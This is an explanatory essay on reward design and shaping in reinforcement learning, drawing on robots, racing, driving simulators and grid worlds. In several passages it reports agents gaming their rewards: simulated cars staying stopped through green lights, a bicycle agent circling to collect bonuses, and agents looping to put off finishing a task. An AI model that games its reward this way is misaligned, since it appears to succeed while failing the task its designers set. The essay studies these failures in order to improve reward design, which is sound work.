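Companies rarely publish the rewards used to train their products, but Disney has published one for a walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*. The robot debuted at Disney Adventure World, near Paris, in 2026 (*Olaf Meets Olaf as Josh Gad Visits the World of Frozen*, 2026). *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with 23 terms, though Disney may have changed it for the park.

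Twelve of the terms mainly reward copying a reference motion that artists drew. On a delivery robot, such terms would be hints, since the customer only wants the parcel. On Olaf they are much closer to a measure of success, because Disney built the robot to move like the character.

Other reward terms protect the robot's hardware. Olaf has a heavy head on a thin neck inside a warm costume, and its neck motors often overheated in early experiments. Müller and colleagues added a penalty that can apply well before a motor overheats. It applies whenever the motor's temperature rises faster than a fixed multiple of the gap between its current temperature and its limit. If the multiple were 0.01 per second, a motor 20 degrees below its limit could warm by 0.2 degrees a second without penalty, while any warming of a motor at its limit would be penalized.

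Loud footsteps also spoiled the illusion for the audience, so the engineers penalized sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed. They capped this penalty only to keep training stable. When a simulated foot hits the ground, the physics engine can produce an unrealistically large jump in speed, and without a cap the resulting penalty could have destabilized training.

Sony's racing agent is another commercial example, released in Gran Turismo 7 (GamesBeat, *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7*). *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward used for the agent's 2021 races against champions. The overtaking reward that stopped the agent from trailing fast opponents was symmetric, like OpenAI's subtraction in Dota 2. The agent gained reward in proportion to the ground it made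 up on a rival, and lost reward at the same rate when the rival gained on it.

Sportsmanship was harder to put into a formula, because human stewards consider context when they decide who is to blame for a collision. The engineers tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but as these became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The engineers then penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added an extra penalty for collisions that were probably unacceptable. This punished the agent for some collisions that were not its fault under racing rules, but it produced more acceptable driving than the penalties that tried to assign blame.

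### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Road driving has the same difficulty with much higher stakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, 13 of which used shaping. In those 13, designers rewarded cars for steering straight, keeping away from other vehicles or overtaking them, and penalized lane changes. Any of these can conflict with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight stated which terms described the goal and which were hints.

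A dense reward can also let the agent collect reward while avoiding the task. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular reward that a simulated car receives at each step for driving at the ideal speed under a set of rules. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a waiting car receives the full reward. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

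The same researchers tried a simpler reward, based on the percentage of the route completed. With the usual amount of data per training update, the simple reward scored 21 on a standard driving measure and the shaped reward scored 34. With four times as much data per update, the simple reward scored 38 and the shaped reward scored 2, because agents trained on the shaped reward often learned not to drive at all. The better reward therefore depended on the amount of data per update, although both settings needed similar computing resources. Hints are still common. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a bonus for speed and a penalty for distance from the lane centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that lane-centre rewards speed up learning, but warns that, combined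 with safety rewards, they can make a car keep following slow traffic.

Knox and colleagues also developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. One compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anybody would rank staying parked higher. The researchers had enough information to test nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return.

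The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, plus a little for gaining speed, and deducts about 2 points for a complete crash, nearly all of it for leaving the lane. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, a parked car earns 0, and a car that arrives safely earns about 1,003. The penalty for crashing is so small that a car that often crashes scores far better than one that stays parked. The reward still doesn't make crashing a goal, because the best policy under it is to arrive safely.

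The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so the researchers asked how much risk each would accept. For a reward function that tested cars at a junction, they estimated a return of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked and 0.8 for a safe crossing. If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.835. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. This reward contained no shaping, so removing hints does not by itself make a reward safe.

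The stricter of the two still favoured driving over not driving even if the car crashed about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash 2,000 times less often. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

These were research systems, and one was a racing game, where crashes injure no one. The researchers also had to estimate the returns, and left out the discounting that most of the papers used in training. But the gap is so large that modest errors in the estimates would not close it.

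### Whether harsh penalties would keep the car parked

The standard objection to the obvious remedy, a much larger crash penalty, is that an agent might correctly learn that it drives too badly to drive at all. Suppose the CARLA reward had subtracted a million points for a crash. Driving would beat staying parked only if fewer than about one trip in a thousand ended in a crash. A beginner that crashed on half its trips would average about −500,000, while a parked car would still earn 0. The beginner would learn to stay parked, and without practice it would not improve.

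Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it is a problem with learning and should not change the definition of good driving. A penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a better driver, so a designer who chooses the penalty to help learning would have to keep changing it. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or writing a true reward with a realistic penalty for crashes and then, only to help learning, starting training with a much smaller penalty and gradually raising it to the true value.

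This answer is persuasive in principle. Seo and colleagues successfully trained walking robots with a similar schedule of growing penalties, although a simulated fall does no damage and their penalties concern style more than safety. Knox and colleagues did not show that an agent can learn to drive from a reward that passes their checks, and left that to later work.

Jaeger and colleagues instead end the episode after a collision, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned, and subtract only 1 more point. They keep this penalty small so that a beginner does not suffer for starting to drive. The full route is worth 100 points, so by their formula a car that drives well and crashes halfway earns 49, and a parked car earns 0. Their reward would therefore fail the same check as the seven older ones. This is partly because they deliberately matched the reward to the benchmark's score.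 That score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so it can also rank a crash halfway above never setting out.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how large the penalty for a crash should be. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple driving reward with a complex one. Both give 2 for reaching the goal, but the simple one subtracts 0.5 for a collision and the complex one subtracts 3. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that designers would not have to invent weights to compare delays, fuel and injuries. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one expected death at $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had trained an agent on a reward expressed in money.

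## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A reward added to help an agent reach a goal can end up competing with that goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and navigate at the same time, so they gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal. They did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On a circle with a 50-metre radius, the agent earned reward for getting 100 metres closer to a distant goal on each lap, and lost none of it while riding away again.

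A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and described a form that avoids them. OpenAI's designers loosely imitated this kind of shaping in their reward for Dota 2.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. In a maze, the potential could be minus the distance to the exit. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds

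F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies with the highest return under the new reward are exactly those with the highest return under the old one. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a path. With discounting, they come to

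[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. The second term depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best before is still best.

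The same argument covers policies that are not the best. Klassen (2016) points out in a set of slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. If one policy's return is 0.2 lower than another's before shaping, it is still 0.2 lower afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands one step from a goal worth 1, with γ at 0.9. A designer who wants to help adds a naive bonus of 1 for each step that brings the agent closer, and no penalty for stepping away. Walking straight into the goal now earns the goal reward and one bonus, which makes 2. But the agent could also step away, step back, and repeat this for ever. It would earn a bonus on every second step, worth

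0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

Never finishing is worth more than twice as much as finishing.

If the potential is instead minus the distance to the goal, the step into the goal earns 1 for reaching it and 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1 for shaping, so finishing is again worth 2. Stepping away earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, and stepping back earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. With the second step discounted, each round trip is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19. Repeating the trip for ever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.

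| What the agent does | Goal reward only | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps into the goal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes one round trip, then steps in | 0.81 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| Goes back and forth for ever | 0 | 4.74 | 1 |

The potential adds exactly 1 to every row because the agent starts at a potential of −1. The loop still earns some shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem means looping gives no policy an advantage, though people sometimes describe it as if loops earned nothing.

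The designer could instead have kept the naive bonus and made it smaller. At a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is the better choice only if the bonus is below about 0.27. At 0.99, the loop loses less value to discounting, so the bonus has to be below about 0.02. A designer would have to redo this calculation for every new task, and in most tasks nobody can do it by hand.

According to Ng and colleagues, the most helpful potential is the return that the best policy can expect from each state. In the example, this is 1 next to the goal, 0.9 two steps away and 0.81 three steps away. With these potentials, every correct step has a total reward of exactly 0, while stepping away from the square beside the goal has an immediate reward of −0.19. The agent could then choose perfectly by looking one step ahead. Anybody who knew these numbers would already have solved the task, so designers approximate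 them. In one test, an agent crossed a grid on which each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves left by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, to allow for wasted moves, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

The 1999 paper also contains a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which never changes the best policy, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

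Suppose two routes of equal length connect the same two states, and a bonus totals 3 along the first and 1 along the second. A potential-based bonus couldn't produce this difference, because its total depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps. In a task where the second route is better by 1, adding the bonus makes the first score higher by 1. A designer who doesn't yet know the environment's dynamics or rewards can't rule out such a task.

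As Bahrpeyma explains, the converse is only that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe whatever the dynamics of the environment, though it is sometimes misread as a claim that every other bonus does harm. On a one-way track, where an agent can only stand still or move forward, the naive bonus is harmless because the agent cannot go back and collect it twice. Bahrpeyma also describes methods that are safe under extra conditions, including one that gives curiosity bonuses and subtracts all of them before the episode ends.

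Part of the result predates the paper usually cited for it. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Porteus proved in 1975 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task, which bears on how far anyone can identify a motive from behaviour.

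### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping is equivalent to a simpler method, setting the agent's initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) considers agents that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each predicting the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward r it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

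Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After the same first step, the errors are

- first learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
- second learner: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where "max" picks the best action in the next state. Φ(s′) is the same for every action there, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two lines are equal. Both learners make the same correction, which leaves their tables still differing by Φ, so the same holds at the next step and every step after it.

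The learners also behave alike. Within any one state, the second learner's estimates are all higher than the first's by the same amount, so the gaps between actions' estimates are the same in both tables. Most methods of choosing an action depend only on those gaps.

A designer who shapes rewards with potentials is in effect following Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the agent's initial value estimates. Experience can overrule these hints, so a bad potential won't change what the agent eventually learns, given enough exploration and time.

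Shaping can still change how long the agent takes to learn the best behaviour. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need a time exponential in the size of the task before it first finds the goal. In a predictable environment, an agent with optimistic estimates needs only polynomial time, because it tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated. Bahrpeyma adds that the exact equivalence holds when estimates are stored in a table and shouldn't be assumed for large neural networks.

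In theory, any potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it can come from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from models that judge images, and improves them during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can safely change during training, provided that each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Using a flawed judge to supply potentials is much safer than using it to produce the reward itself, as Robometer did for the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer. Shaping with a flawed judge only works if there is a separate, accurate measure of success.

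Advice about actions is harder to fit into this form. A person might want to tell an agent to go right or down without saying how good each square is. A 2015 method was meant to convert any such advice into potentials that change over time, without affecting the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with an inferior policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually reducing the bias to zero.

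### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires the final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), to disappear. In an endless task, discounting shrinks it to zero. Most training runs in episodes, though, and an episode can end in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

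*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The other has no reward, but the designer has mistakenly given it a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for reaching the first ending and 1,000γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the worthless ending whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is.

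Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if training cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. The same state may therefore have zero potential in one episode and its usual potential in another. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns reward, every episode that misses it then has the same return, however close the agent came. That is also true without shaping, so the remedy is working as intended, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to give credit for near misses. The method in that paper therefore keeps the final potentials and accepts that the best policy may change.

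More generally, the theorem compares policies and does not predict which one training will find. Agents learn from the rewards of single steps and short stretches of experience, and two reward functions with the same best policy can differ greatly over those steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect on learning in 160 training runs on small grids. In one task, the agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava while seeing only part of the grid. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The results for a seven-by-seven view, averaged over ten runs each, were as follows.

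| Added reward | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from the shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus for getting closer | 0% | 7.7% |

Agents trained with the naive bonus spent their episodes going round in loops, so they seldom died. Of the 20 agents trained with it across this task and an easier one with a wall instead of lava, none learned to reach the goal. The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents through the gap, whereas the straight-line potential drew them towards the lava. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the straight-line potential was worse than no shaping.

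The early deaths follow from Grześ's rule. In these experiments the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the rule also gave lava a potential of 0. With the straight-line potential, an agent that stepped into lava halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying has no advantage over a whole episode, because both endings give the same discounted total of shaping reward and only the goal adds a further reward. But an agent that has rarely or never reached the goal has learned little about that further reward, so the immediate 0.5 can outweigh it. A rule that preserves the best policy can therefore make behaviour more dangerous early in training, which would matter a great deal on a physical robot.

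Some failures have no explanation yet. In the wall task, when agents could see only a five-by-five area of squares, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential moved in loops and never learned the task, although all ten agents without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward this potential gives at every step, even to an agent that stands still. They added a constant to the potentials, which turned that reward into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still failed.

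People who train language models often use the idea of potential-based shaping without its guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical for an agent that browses the web, and gives up strict invariance for rewards that are easier to learn from. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potentials as a model of good feedback on a proof, since the true value of a half-finished proof is unknown. When language models write the reward code, the bonuses usually aren't potential-based at all. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can teach an agent to put off finishing.

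### Potential-based rewards on a running humanoid

Most tests of the theorem have used grids and other simple problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that learned to run at up to about 3.5 metres a second. They began with a baseline reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky commands, high torque, overextended joints and falling. They tuned the reward's weights until the robot ran reasonably well, then fixed them.

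Next they chose three common hints, which rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that moved symmetrically without turning in or out. One group of robots received these as ordinary rewards at every step. A second group received the same formulas as potentials, so only changes in posture counted. A third group received only the baseline reward. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the baseline reward, so that points for posture could not inflate a score.

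All three versions learned to run within about half an hour of computing. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance of 0.946 across the ten runs, compared with 1.905 for ordinary shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The two methods differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. Ordinary shaping often made the robot run worse at high weights, while potential-based shaping was much less sensitive. At ten times its tuned weight, the ordinary reward for an upright torso was worth up to 50 points a step, against at most 10 for matching the commanded speed. A robot has to lean and sway to run well, so the hint outweighed the task reward. Multiplying a potential by ten, by contrast, does not change which policy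 is best.

The guarantee did not strictly apply to this experiment. The theorem's formula made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left out its discount factor and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the theorem's shaping reward at every step. With γ at 0.99, the addition is an ordinary reward worth 1% of Φ(s′). It was small, at most 0.1 points a step for an upright torso, even at ten times the tuned weight.

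The gaits also show how shaping can matter without changing which policy is best. Robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inwards, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and they often fell in fast turns. The potentials corrected this gait and slightly raised the baseline return, so they helped training find a better policy by the original standard. Ordinary shaping also corrected the gait but slightly lowered the baseline return.

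Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form wherever possible, and converting an existing reward takes one line of arithmetic, but most robot engineers still use ordinary shaping. The researchers did not investigate why, though their results suggest some practical reasons. An engineer who has already tuned the weights gains little speed, and the exact version, which carries the guarantee, was the one that trained badly. The evidence is also limited to one simulated robot and three hints.

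A more basic reason is that engineers often want their hints to have a lasting effect. Robots with the ordinary height reward ran with their bodies at 0.596 metres on average, almost exactly the requested 0.6. With the potential, they settled at 0.639. An engineer who had a good reason for choosing 0.6 would prefer the ordinary reward. Disney's engineers wanted the motors in Olaf's neck to stay cool permanently. If they had expressed this as a potential, the robot would have lost reward as a motor warmed up and recovered it as the motor cooled, and the best policy would have been the same as without a temperature term.

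Potentials therefore suit hints that the agent should eventually no longer need, and the task reward must be complete without them. Engineers who use potentials have to decide which reward terms define the goal and which only help the agent learn. Knox and colleagues found this distinction missing from driving papers.

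## Why the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the designer's goal

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the designer's reward, but a limited agent may never find that policy. It may run out of training time, plan too few steps ahead, or fail to perceive something important. A designer who expects this can sometimes get better results from a reward whose best policy is different.

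### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. A reward function usually does two jobs at once, measuring how well the agent did and guiding what it learns. They gave each job its own function. Let F be the designer's measure of success, and let the designer choose from a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate R, an agent A learns from R and produces a history h, a record of everything it observed and did. The *optimal reward* is the candidate with the highest value of

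E[F(h)], where h is the history of agent A learning from R,

and E stands for the average over chance events and over the environments the agent might face.

A candidate reward doesn't have to resemble F. If an agent scores 40 on F when it learns from F and 55 when it learns from an odd-looking alternative, the alternative is the better reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, note that the optimal reward always does at least as well as F, as long as F is one of the candidates. That guarantee covers only the true optimum, and a search that tests each candidate only a few times may pick a different reward.

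Barto also co-wrote the textbook that advises designers to reward only outcomes, though Booth and colleagues point out that the textbook itself adds a bonus to make an agent explore.

### Hungry Thirsty

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in Hungry Thirsty, a six-by-six grid world with walls, food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, but a meal satisfies it for only one step. Eating fails while the agent is thirsty. Drinking quenches its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% at each step. Drinking earns no points, so the agent needs water only so that it can eat.

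The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They let agents learn from each function for 75,000 steps, with the food and water in randomly chosen corners. The best reward function they found was:

| The agent is | Points on the designer's measure | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
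| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gains 0.04 a step by drinking, although the designer's measure gives no credit for drinking. Every reward that outperformed the best reward that ignored thirst penalized thirst in this way. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some agents with other rewards were free of thirst far more of the time but didn't eat often enough. The table also gives more reward for a meal if the agent has just become thirsty, a preference that nobody would be likely to write by hand.

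The negative rewards also encourage the agent to explore, because its value estimates start close to zero, which is optimistic when most steps lose a little reward. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise matches the designer's measure exactly, but rewards of this kind did very poorly, presumably because they didn't encourage exploration in this way.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life. The best reward penalized a hungry agent slightly less when it opened a box. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Singh and colleagues compare this early play to what psychologists call intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting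 or enjoyable in itself.

### The argument from limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explained when a different reward should help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer wants behaviour that scores well on the designer's own measure. The agent's reward is one of the settings the designer can adjust to get it, like the learning rate.
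2. Practical agents are limited in how far they can plan, what they can perceive or remember, and how much experience they can gather.
3. Because of these limits, an agent that pursues the designer's goal directly may fall well short of the best possible behaviour.
4. A different reward can make up for some of the shortfall.
5. It can therefore be a mistake to give an agent the designer's own goal, and which reward works best depends on the agent's limits.

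Few engineers would dispute the first three steps, but the fourth is less obvious. Sorg (2011) admits in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will generally be bad at maximizing others too. But some rewards are easier for a particular agent to pursue, and these can still lead it to behaviour that the designer values.

Sorg and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. In one version, the bird can't see a worm until reaching it and can't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of its world and plans carefully, but the model represents the state of the world only by what the bird currently sees. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken from its current position,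 and searched for the best balance between this reward and the one for eating.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | Fewer than 1 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Best combination of rewards | 745 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 1,153 |

The bird that pursued the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it got stuck because its faulty model led it to expect worms where it had found them before. The best combination of rewards gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. The fully capable bird had a better memory and didn't need the reward for novelty.

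Putting the hint into the agent's initial value estimates, or using potential-based shaping, wouldn't have worked here. The worms keep moving, so the bird needs to keep exploring for its whole life, but experience would gradually erase the hint.

Agents with other limits needed different rewards. In a grid with a dark room, the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, so it repeatedly entered and left on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. With a penalty for visiting places its model predicted badly, the agent learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as often. The same reward weights also worked well in a different grid, where a strong fan blew the agent off course and its model failed for a different reason. A reward can therefore suit a general kind of limit and not just one task, though both grids were tiny and the researchers had built them to expose particular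 weaknesses.

Sorg applies the same reasoning to people. He cites a 2006 paper by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who ask why many people remain afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them, so evolution may have favored a general fear of snakes. A creature that understood the world perfectly could simply aim to have as many descendants as possible.

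### What happens as the limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it could see the worm. The worm was never more than eight planning steps away, so a bird that planned eight steps ahead behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating, and no other reward could improve on that. A bird that didn't plan at all acted at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

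The result at eight steps illustrates a general point. If an agent can find the best possible behaviour for any reward, then rewarding it with F will, almost by definition, produce the highest possible score on F. So when a different reward produces a higher score on F, the designer learns that the agent could not find the best behaviour when rewarded with F.

A reward that makes up for a learner's limit can become harmful once the limit is gone. In an example from Sorg's thesis, an agent can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish. A worm is worth 0.04 points to the designer and a fish is worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, which requires picking up a worm, carrying it to the other end of the grid without eating it, and then going back for another.

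Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of different lengths. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalized fish, reversing the designer's preferences. An agent with that little time could learn to fish but wouldn't live long enough to make up for the worms it had missed. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and penalized eating worms.

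The switch happens so late because an agent needs time to learn to fish and then more time to make up for the worms it missed. An agent that eats a worm at nearly every step collects about 1,040 points in 26,000 steps. An agent that spends 12,000 of those steps learning to fish has 14,000 left, so it must catch a fish about every 13 steps to match that score. After step 26,000, it pulls steadily ahead. If a designer tuned the reward for a short life and then let the agent live longer, the agent would go on eating worms and avoiding the more valuable fish.

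When Sorg rewarded agents with the designer's own values, changed only by adding the best constant to every reward, the agents didn't switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. So the best reward had an advantage even in long lifetimes, because it stopped the agent from eating its bait while it was learning.

These experiments show that better rewards exist, but the researchers found them by brute force, which may take more effort than improving the agent. Bratman and colleagues asked whether an agent with a fixed amount of computing time should spend some of it looking for a better reward. In a small foraging task, doing so helped when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, ordinary planning with the designer's reward did better. In the board game Othello, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at some settings,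 but agents that searched still played better than ordinary agents given the same total time.

### A good reward for one learner can be bad for another

The optimal reward for a task depends on the agent. Changing the learning algorithm, or even one of its settings, could change which reward is best. Booth and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes.

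They began with 5,196 reward functions and Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates. They trained ten agents on each reward function and ranked the functions by the number of steps on which the agents were not hungry. Then they changed a setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

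| What changed | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.07 means the two rankings put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Over 1,000 further runs at each setting, agents trained with one reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

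The comparisons between discount factors are hard to interpret because a different discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward, as well as how easily the agent learns it. But the learning rate affects only learning, and changing it altered the ranking almost as much. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each score was an average of only ten runs.

Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written by hand. Most pairs of algorithms ranked the rewards in nearly unrelated orders. The highest correlation, 0.25, was between PPO and A2C, two methods that adjust the policy directly. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward because its scores differed so much, so luck had probably exaggerated the gap. The gap was still large in 30 further runs, with averages of about 139,000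 and 15,000.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's own measure, without shaping. This result qualifies the earlier experiments by showing that a limited learner doesn't always need a special reward, and that shaping that helps one algorithm can hinder another.

These findings also complicate comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward until a new algorithm works well, then removes one component of the algorithm and finds that performance drops. The component may be valuable, or performance may have dropped because the reward was tuned to an algorithm that included it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward function to define the task and a second to help the learner learn, and treating the second as a setting of the learner. Evaluations would then use only the first.

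### How 30 experts designed a reward

In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. A designer who tries a reward, looks at the trained agent and adjusts the reward is in effect solving the optimal reward problem by hand. To see how well this method works, the researchers watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

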